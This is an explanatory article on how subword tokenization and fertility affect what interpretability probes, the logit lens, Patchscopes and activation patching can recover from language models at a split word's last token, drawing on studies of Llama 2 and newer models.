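# How splitting words into subword tokens affects what probes can read from language models

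## Subword tokens, fertility and what a probe at the last token measures

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits text into subword tokens from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, and passes their index numbers to the model. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a single character or a single byte. The number of tokens per word varies widely. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found an average of 1.2 tokens per word for English and nine for Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia.

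Researchers who study what a model represents internally often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a word, such as whether a noun is plural, from the vector the model computes at that word. A word split into several tokens has several vectors, and researchers usually use the one at the last token. If probes at the last token do worse on heavily split words, findings about rare words, personal names or poorly served languages may partly reflect the tokenizer. The size of this effect has been hard to establish because the words that tokenizers split are mostly also the words that appear least often in the training data.

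### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most current vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes, counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Suppose the training text consists of "rain" ten times, "train" six times, "trail" three times and "paid" twice. The starting vocabulary is the eight letters in those words, and the first four merges are as follows.

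| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + i | 21 | ai |
| 2 | r + ai | 19 | rai |
| 3 | rai + n | 16 | rain |
| 4 | t + rain | 6 | train |

If the procedure stops here, the vocabulary has twelve entries. To tokenize a new text, the program splits each word into letters and applies the merges in order. "Rain" and "train" each become one token. "Trail" becomes t, rai, l, and "paid" becomes p, ai, d, because the pairs needed to complete them ranked too low in the count to be merged before the procedure stopped. The unseen word "drain" becomes d, rain. The misspelling "trian" contains none of the merged pairs and stays in five pieces, so swapping two letters turns one token into five. The name "nadia" also stays in five pieces.

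The main alternative, the unigram method, starts with a large set of candidate pieces and shrinks it. It assigns each piece a probability, discards those that contribute least to the probability of the training text, and splits a word into its most probable sequence of remaining pieces. With both methods, whether a string stays whole depends on its frequency in the tokenizer's training text. Words in scripts that hardly occur in that text are split the most. As Somide notes, they can be split into single bytes, and one Ethiopic character takes up three bytes.

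Vocabulary size is only a rough guide to how many tokens serve a given language, because languages share the vocabulary unevenly. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) ran seven tokenizers on two megabytes of text in each of 100 languages and counted the distinct tokens that each tokenizer used. On Chinese, the tokenizer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used 42,000 distinct tokens, while that of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, used 6,500. Google's Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, but an average language used only 5.3% of it. The share of a vocabulary that a language uses is called that language's vocabulary allocation.

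*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *vidpovidalnist* in Latin letters, takes four tokens in Meta's Llama 3.3 and eight in DeepSeek V3, although both vocabularies hold about 128,000 entries. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a larger vocabulary but splits the word into nine. Llama's pieces (*vid, povid, al, nist*) roughly follow the word's meaningful parts, whereas several of Qwen's are single letters. Ovcharov attributes the difference to the share of each vocabulary's merges devoted to Cyrillic. Because a word's token count depends on the tokenizer, a word that counts as heavily split in an experiment on one model may be nearly whole in another.

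### Fertility, and two measures beside it

The standard summary of all this is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

F = N / W

where N is the number of tokens that the tokenizer produces for a text and W the number of words in it. For a whole corpus Somide adds up all tokens and all words before dividing. Averaging the fertilities of single sentences gives a different answer. Take a two-word sentence with six tokens and an eighteen-word sentence with eighteen: the average of the two ratios is 2.0, but the text as a whole has 24 tokens for 20 words, a fertility of 1.2.

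Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, reported a second figure next to fertility, the share of words that the tokenizer splits at all:

S = (words with two or more tokens) / W

Fertility in their account captures how aggressively a tokenizer splits, and the share of split words how often it does so. A third measure leaves running text aside. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, proposed the single-token retention rate, which starts from a list of n different words and counts each of them once:

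R = 100 × (listed words with exactly one token) / n

We can compute all three measures with the toy tokenizer above on the sentence "i train in rain, i train in pain", ignoring the comma. The token counts are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, which makes 12 tokens for 8 words and a fertility of 1.5. Three of the eight words are split ("in" twice and "pain" once), or 37.5%. Three of the five distinct words are single tokens, so the retention rate is 60% if those five words are used as the list.

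An average can hide a great deal, as two invented texts of ten words make plain.

| | Tokens in each word | Fertility | Share of split words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Text B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 | 2.0 | 20% |

A probing study on text A would include no unsplit words. On text B, the average accuracy would mostly reflect unsplit words, and any trouble with long splits would affect only two items in ten. Fertility alone would not distinguish the two texts.

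Fertility and retention rate can give conflicting pictures of how well a real tokenizer handles a language. Of the six tokenizers that Nayeem and colleagues tested, the one for Qwen2.5-72B had the highest fertility on Chinese news, at 2.40 tokens per word, but also one of the two highest retention rates on a list of 1,000 common Chinese words. Hindi had the lowest retention rate in every tokenizer.

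### Current figures

Somide's measurements use FLORES-200+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, translated by professionals. The table gives tokens per word for a selection of languages. N'Ko here means text in the N'Ko script of West Africa.

| Language | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| French | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
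| Swahili | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Yoruba | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Zulu | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Amharic | 9.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 11.9 |
| N'Ko | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 10.9 |

English hardly moves from one tokenizer to the next. Amharic moves by a factor of four, and between two generations of Meta's Llama it fell from 11.9 to 3.7 as the vocabulary grew from 128,000 entries to about 200,000. (Meta also trained Llama 4 on far more multilingual text, so the two generations make a poor experiment on splitting as such.)

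European languages span a narrower range. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) measured nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. They found 1.4 to 1.9 tokens per word for English, German, Dutch and the larger Romance languages, and 2.6 to 3.1 for a group that includes Finnish, Hungarian, Greek and Maltese. The figures for each language were nearly the same across providers, except that Claude Opus 4.8 used roughly 50% more tokens per word than the median model.

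Hakimov and colleagues' English figure of about 1.4 tokens per word is higher than Somide's 1.2, probably in part because they used Wikipedia, which is full of names and technical terms. Ovcharov found the same tendency in Ukrainian, where Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer produced 2.16 tokens per word on news and 2.52 on Wikipedia. The tokenizers ranked in the same order on both kinds of text, so rankings carry over between texts better than absolute values do. None of these numbers by itself isolates an effect of splitting, since languages with high fertility also tend to have less training text and more complex word forms.

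### Where there are no spaces

Measuring fertility requires counting words, and for many languages the researcher has to decide what to count. Chinese writers put no spaces between words and Thai writers put them only between phrases, so a program that splits text at spaces would treat a whole Thai phrase as one word and report a fertility that is far too high. Gubler therefore counts characters for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and syllables for Tibetan. Counted this way, fertility can fall below 1, which is impossible under the word-based definition. Kimi K2 averages 0.67 tokens per character for Chinese, and Gemma 3 averages 0.37 for Thai, or nearly three characters per token.

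Fertility figures for Chinese depend heavily on the unit counted. Nayeem and colleagues report 1.8 to 2.4 tokens per word, higher than any of their figures for English, French or Spanish. Gubler reports 0.67 tokens per character, lower than any word-based figure for any language. Both results are valid, but neither is directly comparable with the 1.2 for English, and Hakimov and colleagues flag their own Chinese values for this reason. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) defines fertility as tokens per chosen unit, which can be a word, character or byte. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) omits fertility where it would be misleading and reports tokens per 100 characters.

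Characters and bytes are also flawed units for comparing languages. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three or four for a Chinese character, so bytes per token partly measures the encoding. Words separated by spaces aren't always comparable either. Somide points out that one written word of Zulu or Kinyarwanda can express what takes a clause in English. Gubler advises comparing tokenizers within a single language and distrusting comparisons between languages, but studies of whether fertility explains differences between languages have to make such comparisons.

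### Reading a word at its last token

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, using a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry. A stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B) then revises that vector. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. In left-to-right models such as GPT and Llama, it moves information only from earlier positions to later ones.

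A researcher usually trains a separate probe for every layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, who probed 25 models for the dictionary form and the grammatical form of words, used a linear probe with an exact solution. Place the hidden states of m training words, each d numbers long, in the rows of a matrix X. Record the correct answers in a matrix Y with one column per class, putting a 1 in the right column of each row and 0 in the others. The weights of the probe are then

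B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large weights. For a new word with hidden state h, the product hB gives one score per class, and the highest score is the prediction. Since such a probe can only weight the numbers and add them up, high accuracy on new examples means that the property is present in the hidden state in a simply accessible form. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter. Decodability, the usual word for how well a probe recovers a property, always refers to a particular layer and position.

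Probes read a word's last token because, with one-way attention, a hidden state can depend only on the current and earlier tokens. If "trail" is split into t, rai and l, the word could be almost anything starting with t at the first token, and it could still be "trait" at the second. Only at the third can a hidden state depend on all the letters, so the final subword token is the earliest fair place to probe for the word. In a model like BERT, where attention runs in both directions, the hidden state at every token can depend on the whole word, so the choice of position is more of a convention. Li and Subramani read the last token in all their models, citing earlier work that located word-level meaning there.

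The comparison is fair, but a split word starts with less information at its last token. Before any layer has run, the lookup table supplies a vector specific to "rain", but for "trail" it supplies only the vector for l, which is shared by every word whose last token is l. Anything more specific has to come from the two earlier positions through attention, a process called detokenization that takes at least one layer. The size of this handicap should depend on the property being probed. If a tokenizer splits "walked" into walk and ed, the last token reveals the tense immediately but does not identify the verb.

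The same asymmetry affects what a given accuracy is worth. With enough dimensions a probe can simply memorize which word goes with which label. To estimate how much it does so, Li and Subramani assigned a random label to each word form, trained an identical probe on the random labels, and subtracted:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

An unsplit word's early hidden states stay close to one fixed vector, so the word should be easier for a probe to memorize than a split word that shares its last token with hundreds of others. Suppose a probe scores 90% on unsplit words and 80% on split ones, while the control probe scores 50% and 40%. Accuracy differs by ten points, but selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy minus the control probe's, is 40 points for both groups.

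Some evidence on split words comes from the logit lens, a method that needs no training. A model's last step is to compare the final hidden state with one output vector for each vocabulary entry, and the scores determine the next token. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer and reports the entry that the hidden state most resembles. It can return only vocabulary entries, so with the toy vocabulary it could return "rain" but never "trail". The hidden state at the end of a split word may therefore represent the word even if the logit lens returns nothing recognizable there.

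### Weaker signals and later signals

Splitting a word could make a property harder to decode in two ways, and studies do not always distinguish them. The property might never become as readable as it is for unsplit words, which lowers peak accuracy across the layers. Or it might become just as readable, but only deeper in the model. The emergence layer, the first layer at which accuracy reaches a stated threshold, measures this delay. The invented figures below, for a six-layer model, show one case of each.

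| Accuracy (%) at layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | First layer at 70% | First layer at 90% of own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit words | 70 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1 | 2 |
| Split words, later signal | 40 | 55 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 3 | 4 |
| Split words, weaker signal | 56 | 68 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 3 | 2 |

With a fixed threshold of 70%, the signals for both kinds of split word seem to emerge at layer 3, two layers later than the signal for unsplit words. For the weaker signal, this delay is an artifact. Its curve is the unsplit curve multiplied by 0.8, so it rises at the same layers but reaches a fixed threshold later. Setting the threshold relative to each curve's own peak distinguishes the two cases. The later signal then emerges at layer 4, while the weaker one emerges at layer 2, as does the signal for unsplit words.

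If the model needs a few layers to assemble the pieces and then processes the word like any other, we would expect a delay with a full recovery. A peak that stays low could mean that the assembly fails, but it could equally mean that the model never learned much about the word, in which case a single token for it might not have helped. Reading only layer 2 would reveal a deficit in both rows, but not whether it disappears in later layers.

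## Words and misspellings that Llama 2 must read in pieces

In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested whether a language model reassembles a split word at its last token. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to 2022 work that found neurons responding to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split the word into "Libert" and "arian". Kaplan's group looked for the effect in thousands of words, mainly using the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens.

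### Telling words from nonwords

For their first experiment, Kaplan and colleagues drew 10,000 English words from a collection of Project Gutenberg books. Llama 2's tokenizer splits each word into two, three or four tokens. To make nonwords, they shuffled the tokens among the words but kept each token in its usual position, so that *ing* from "directing" still came at the end. They then trained a probe, a nearest-neighbor classifier, on each layer's hidden states. It labels a new hidden state based on the four closest training examples.

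At the last token, accuracy started near the chance level of 50%, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of words with three or more pieces, it reached only 61%. The opening pieces of a nonword are also a random combination, so a probe that only detected unusual token combinations should have scored higher there. This control is imperfect because a random opening can still begin a real word, but it supports probing split words only at the last token.

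The real words that the probe rejected were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". The nonwords it accepted included "nonwith". All 10,000 words were split into multiple tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether the probe rejected "Unitarianism" because it was split or because it was rare in the model's training data.

### Splitting words that have a token of their own

The next two experiments come closer to separating the effect of splitting from that of rarity. Kaplan and colleagues took words from Wikipedia text that Llama 2 reads as single tokens and broke them at random into two to five pieces, for example "cats" into *ca* and *ts*. The model had learned these words as wholes, so any failure is unlikely to be because the word was unfamiliar. The researchers fed in the pieces after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text, and applied the logit lens to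 the hidden state at the last piece. They compared this state with the vectors of the input lookup table instead of the output vectors, because they wanted to identify the current word, not the next one. A word counted as recovered if its vector was the closest to the hidden state.

From layer 8 on, the lens recovered most words. The rate peaked at just over 80% at layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the later layers prepare the prediction of the next token. The lens recovered 93.2% of the words in at least one layer. Leaving out the preceding text lowered the rates only slightly.

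In the misspelling experiment, the researchers swapped two neighboring letters in a word, deleted a letter or inserted one. "Development" is a single token, but "develoment" becomes *de, vel, oment* and "develfopment" becomes *dev, elf, op, ment*. The lens recovered about 40% of the intended words at the best layer, again around layer 15. It recovered 66% of them in at least one layer.

Since both experiments used words with a token of their own, the gap between 80% and 40% suggests that most of the damage from a typo comes from the altered letters and the misleading pieces they produce (*elf* has nothing to do with development), and less from the split itself. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not match the two sets for number of pieces. Typos made the signal weaker on average but not later, as both curves peaked at about the same depth. But the gap between 40% and 66% means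 that about a quarter of the misspelled words were recoverable only at some layer other than the best one, so a probe fixed at layer 15 would miss them.

The right comparison for the 80% is the rate for intact words at layer 15, rather than 100%. An intact word's hidden state probably also moves away from its input vector as the layers update it, so that rate may be well below 100%.

### Patchscopes, for words without a token

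The logit lens cannot identify words that the tokenizer splits. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues used a method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). The researcher runs the model on a text and copies the hidden state at one position and layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt containing a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's hidden state at a chosen layer with the copy, and lets the model continue. The second prompt determines what information the model outputs from the copied state. Kaplan's group used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replaced the hidden state of X at the input layer, and counted a success when the model produced all the tokens of the original word.

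The method can show how a model builds up the meaning of a phrase across layers. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander the Great.

Llama 2 repeated 64% of the naturally split words when given hidden states from layers 5 to 7. It repeated 77.4% of them when given a hidden state from at least one of its layers.

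| Words | Cause of the split | Method | Best layers | At any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in the vocabulary | Random split | Logit lens | Over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| One token in the vocabulary | Misspelling | Logit lens | About 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| No token in the vocabulary | The tokenizer | Patchscopes | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

The table's results for naturally and artificially split words come from different methods, so they do not show that Llama 2 assembles naturally split words ten layers earlier, or that natural splits do more harm than random ones. The logit lens reads the hidden state as it is. Patchscopes, as Kaplan's group used it, sends the hidden state through the whole model again, and those layers can finish a word that was only half assembled. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the copied state need not contain everything the model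 goes on to produce. Patchscopes should therefore succeed from earlier layers than the logit lens, even on identical words.

The criteria also differ, since one method requires the right entry to rank above 32,000 others, while the other requires the model to generate several tokens in order without a mistake. The words differ as well, because those without their own token are usually rarer. Comparing the groups would require running Patchscopes on all of them, including intact single-token words.

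Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it can recognize from their pieces. In a later experiment with a slightly different prompt, Patchscopes recovered about 73% of the split words tested from English Wikipedia, 58% from biomedical abstracts and 16% from Arabic Wikipedia. Llama 2's tokenizer handles Arabic poorly, but Meta also trained the model mostly on English, so the 16% can't be attributed to splitting alone.

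Membership in the inner lexicon is probably a matter of degree. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the whole word, so a model may have partly assembled a word that Patchscopes fails to recover.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a word's last piece attends heavily to the earlier pieces in layers 1 and 2 and much less in later layers. The feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes every position separately, then add a vector resembling the whole word. When the researchers split words such as "eating" into *eat* and *ing* and deleted the feed-forward contributions that resembled the whole word, recovery fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random contributions made almost no difference. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces English detokenization in the same model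 to layer 1.

### Token erasure

If the last position gains a representation of the whole word, it may lose other information. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained separate linear probes for each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Some were trained to identify the token at the current position, and others to identify the tokens one, two and three places back. The training data was 428,000 tokens of mixed text, and the test data was Wikipedia articles.

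At the last token of split words (80,606 cases in Llama 2), the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. It declined far less at other tokens. The same drop appeared at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", but not at their first or middle tokens, so too few names in the probes' training data is unlikely to explain it. For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into *n, ort, he, astern*. After a few layers, a probe at *astern* can no longer reliably identify *astern* or the preceding token, *he*.

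Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. From this drop they built a score that is high when the tokens inside a sequence become unreadable but those outside do not, and they used it to search text for sequences that the model treats as units. The search detected split words poorly, finding under 2% of those in the articles with Llama 2 and only 0.1% with Llama 3. So erasure is clear on average, but we cannot use it to determine whether the model has assembled a particular word.

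"Erasure" is also a strong term for what the probes measured. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts lead to different hidden states and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from those states. Given their result, it is safer to say that the pieces are no longer linearly readable at the last position than that the model has discarded them.

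How erasure affects a probe depends on the property being probed. A probe for spelling may do worse on a split word at layer 10 than at layer 1, while a probe for meaning may do better. A model that no longer represents *ed* as a token in "walked" may still represent the past tense in another form.

### What typos do inside newer models

The gap between random splits and typos in Llama 2 raised the question of how much of a model's reaction to a typo is a reaction to the extra tokens. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, included a control for this. They gave models of the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"), using only items that the model got right. They prepared each definition in three versions. In the clean one "young" is a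 single token, in the typo version "youneg" becomes *you, neg*, and in the split version the correctly spelled word enters as *y, oung*, so that the number of tokens matches the typo version. They scored every neuron by

Δ = activation on typos − max(activation on clean text, activation on split text)

A neuron might have average activations of 0.2 on clean text, 0.7 on split text and 0.8 on typos. Without the control, the difference of 0.6 between typos and clean text would make it look like a strong typo detector. The control lowers its score to 0.1, because the neuron mainly responds to splitting.

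In every model, some of the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores were in the middle layers. Gemma 2 had many more in the early layers, and the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the late ones. Switching these neurons off in the smallest Gemma 2 model cut accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, but it cut accuracy on clean definitions even more, from 100% to 84%, so the neurons were not specialized for misspellings. Switching off an equal number of random neurons changed either figure by at most two points.

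Attention in each layer is made up of parallel units called heads. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more widely over the text. In the two larger Gemma 2 models, removing these heads did less harm than removing random ones. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish components that repair a typo from components that the typo disturbs.

*Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares scrambled words with their intact forms, which the logit-lens experiments do not do. The researchers scrambled the inner letters of long words that Llama 3 models read as one token. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece of the scrambled word and that of the intact word, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, the similarity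 rose from almost 0 to nearly 1 by the last layer. When all of them were scrambled, it ended at about 0.5. Masking the rest of the sentence had little effect. The experiment did not test correctly spelled words split into extra pieces, so it cannot separate the effect of the misspelling from that of the split.

High similarity may also hide differences that matter. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted the prompts of five models, for example by shuffling letters within words, and compared prompts that the model still answered correctly with prompts on which it failed. After spelling errors, the hidden states of the two groups often had about the same cosine similarity to those of the clean prompt, but linear probes separated the groups better than cosine similarity did. Probes could detect from the earliest layers that a prompt was corrupted, with an AUROC of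 0.96 to 1.00. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random corrupted prompt higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.) Predicting from the first layer whether the model would fail was harder, with an average AUROC of 0.78.

Korean letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, so one wrong keystroke can turn a block into a different valid syllable or break it into loose letters, a kind of typo that English doesn't have. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put such errors into 35,030 Korean exam questions. The accuracy of four models fell by up to ten points.

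Typos in a question moved the hidden states in a characteristic direction, whether or not the model answered correctly. This direction differed from the one that separates right from wrong answers on clean questions. A linear probe trained on three types of letter error detected the fourth type with an average AUROC of 0.905 to 0.943, depending on the model. Deleting spaces, by contrast, hardly affected accuracy and left only a weak trace in the hidden states.

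The probes in Lee and Lee and in Garg and Beck read the last token of the whole prompt, not of the misspelled word, and they detect corruption or failure rather than properties of words. Their results still suggest that a probe trained on clean text may fail on misspelled text because the hidden states have shifted as a group. This could happen even if the property it looks for is still there and a probe trained on misspelled text would find it.

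### A word's identity and its attributes

Most of these experiments test whether the model recovers *which word* it has read, whereas probing studies usually test for an attribute of the word, such as its part of speech. A model that fails the first test may still pass the second. If the hidden state at the end of a misspelled "doctor" lies closest to "nurse", the logit lens result counts as a failure, but a probe for medical occupations would be right. A model could also, in principle, repeat a rare word correctly without having learned what it means, so identifying the word doesn't guarantee that a probe can read its attributes.

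Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens, split each name in two, and then deleted feed-forward contributions as they had done with "eating".

| Country name in the prompt | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| One token | 95% |
| Two tokens | 88% |
| Two tokens, random contributions deleted | 74% |
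| Two tokens, contributions resembling the country's name deleted | 41% |

Splitting a familiar name lowered accuracy by seven points. Deleting the contributions that resembled the name lowered it by 33 points more than deleting random ones, so the model relies on recovering the name when it retrieves the fact. But it still got 41% right after the deletion. Either some of the name survived, as happened with 18% of the words like "eating", or the model can sometimes retrieve the capital without first recovering the name. To decide between these explanations, we would need to check, for each country, whether the name was still recoverable when the model answered correctly.

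Other results also suggest that the link is loose. Feucht and colleagues observed erasure on factual prompts that the models answered correctly, so a model can use facts about a name when linear probes can no longer read the name's pieces. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed newer models text as single characters. They recovered 51–55% of the original tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only two to nine points on question answering. They recovered 56–71% in Llama-3.2-3B, but it lost 31 to 36 points. Recovery rates are therefore an unreliable way to compare models, although recovery still matters within a model, because deleting the recovered words from early layers lowered accuracy.

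The missing experiment is an attribute probe on words whose identity cannot be recovered, such as the 22.6% that Llama 2 never repeated. A researcher would sort split words by whether Patchscopes recovers them at any layer, train a probe for some attribute on other words, and score it on the two groups separately. The last piece alone can hint at the attribute (*ist* often ends a word for a person), so the test also needs a baseline from a probe given only that piece's lookup vector. The invented figures below, for 1,000 split words, show possible outcomes.

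| | Recovered (800 words) | Not recovered (200 words) | Floor for the 200 words | All 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lost with identity | 90% | 55% | 55% | 83% |
| Attribute survives | 90% | 80% | 55% | 88% |

The two cases differ by only five points in overall accuracy, so a study that reported only that measure could easily miss the distinction between them. In the first case, the model adds no information about the unrecovered words beyond what their last piece provides. In the second, it represents most of the information the probe tests for, but not in a form that lets it repeat the word.

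Patchscopes can also query attributes directly, with a prompt such as "The capital of X is". Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that such prompts clearly beat trained probes on six of twelve attribute tasks. Using Patchscopes to read both identity and attributes would remove the mismatch between readouts. However, a correct answer would show only that the hidden state is enough for the model to look the attribute up, whereas a linear probe tests whether the hidden state already contains the attribute.

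Either version of the test would need to match the two groups for word frequency and number of pieces, because the unrecovered words are probably rarer.

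## The same word, whole and split

Kaplan and colleagues split "cats", a word that has its own token, into smaller tokens. Splitting a word this way changes only its tokens, so its frequency, meaning and grammar cannot explain a difference between the whole and split versions. The tokenizer's own output for a word is called the canonical tokenization, which for "cats" is a single token.

Kaplan and colleagues compared the hidden state of a split word with the word's vector in the input lookup table. A fairer comparison is with the hidden state that the same model computes for the intact word at the same layer. Busigin and Pinter based their study of Llama 2 7B on this comparison, using 8,933 English words that each have their own token.

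### Canonicity

Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of two hidden states:

canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

Here h_split is the hidden state at the last piece of the split word, and h_whole is the hidden state at the single token of the unsplit word. Both come from the second-to-last layer. Busigin and Pinter avoided the last layer because it reshapes the hidden state to predict the next token.

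Splits with higher canonicity tend to change the model's next-token prediction less often. Busigin and Pinter ranked the two-piece splits by canonicity and divided them into five equal groups. The model's most probable next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of cases in the top group, where canonicity averaged 0.97, but in only 24% in the bottom group, where it averaged 0.65. The model can therefore predict a different token even when the cosine similarity is fairly high.

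Some probes may still work when canonicity is low, because a linear probe for tense or number uses only a few directions in the vectors.

### Where the split falls

The word "advanced" shows how much it can matter where a word is split. When it is split as ad|vanced, the model predicts nearly the same continuations as for the intact word, such as "technology". When it is split as advance|d, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* began "draft" or "diet". Both versions have two tokens, so token count cannot explain the difference.

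Canonicity also depends on the split in other words. It is 0.96 for sh|own but 0.29 for show|n, and 0.92 for c|ried but 0.29 for cr|ied, so low scores are not limited to splits that leave a single letter at the end. Busigin and Pinter picked most of these examples from the words with the largest differences, and a typical word will vary less. Still, advance|d and show|n score low even though they are the splits a grammarian would choose. A study that groups words only by their number of tokens averages over these differences.

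### Attention first, then the feed-forward network

Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones to find out which parts of the model assemble a word. The words in each pair share either their last piece, as in po|or (canonicity 0.91) and err|or (0.48), or their first piece, as in fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51). They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each type.

If both words end in *or*, the last position starts out identical in the two runs, so whatever makes "poor" succeed must come from the earlier piece through attention. If both words begin with *fo*, attention can draw on almost the same information, so the difference must arise from how the model processes *lder* or *od*.

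The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on both words, copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failing run at the same layer and position, and let the model finish. If the failing run on err|or now ends close to the hidden state for the intact word "poor", the copied component carried what the model needed to build "poor". The score is

gap closed = (patched − failing) / (successful − failing)

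where each term is a similarity to the intact word from the successful run. Copying the attention output at layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, while the successful splits themselves reached 0.91. That closes (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap. (Busigin and Pinter number layers from zero, so layer 1 is the model's second.)

In pairs with the same first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward network (MLP) closed 53%. So attention first carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP then combines that signal with the last piece.

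Two controls suggest that this is mostly specific to assembling words. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed 8% of the gap. Applying the same patch to ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6%, compared with 51% for split words on the same scale.

The attention signal comes largely from three heads, which together close 39% of the gap. The signal's cosine similarity with the whole word's vector is only about 0.05, so a logit lens would not yet find the word. Switching off layer 1's MLP at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

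When Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly. They take this as evidence against a lookup, in which the network either retrieves a stored word or does not. The inference seems weak, because scaling the output of a lookup would also produce a smooth curve.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* provides evidence for the attention stage without running a model. It uses the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer to compute how strongly each token attends to each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. For the token "iens", the two strongest partners in one head are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", they are "Peter" and "Jesse". The layer also attends more strongly to nearby tokens, whatever they are, which helps keep the pieces of a word together.

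### Longer splits take a few more layers

Busigin and Pinter next split words into as many as six pieces and paired words that differ only in the first piece, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. They copied the entire hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, and looked for the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. It was layer 2 for two-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. Most of the increase comes from going from two pieces to three, which adds about three layers, while each further piece adds less than one.

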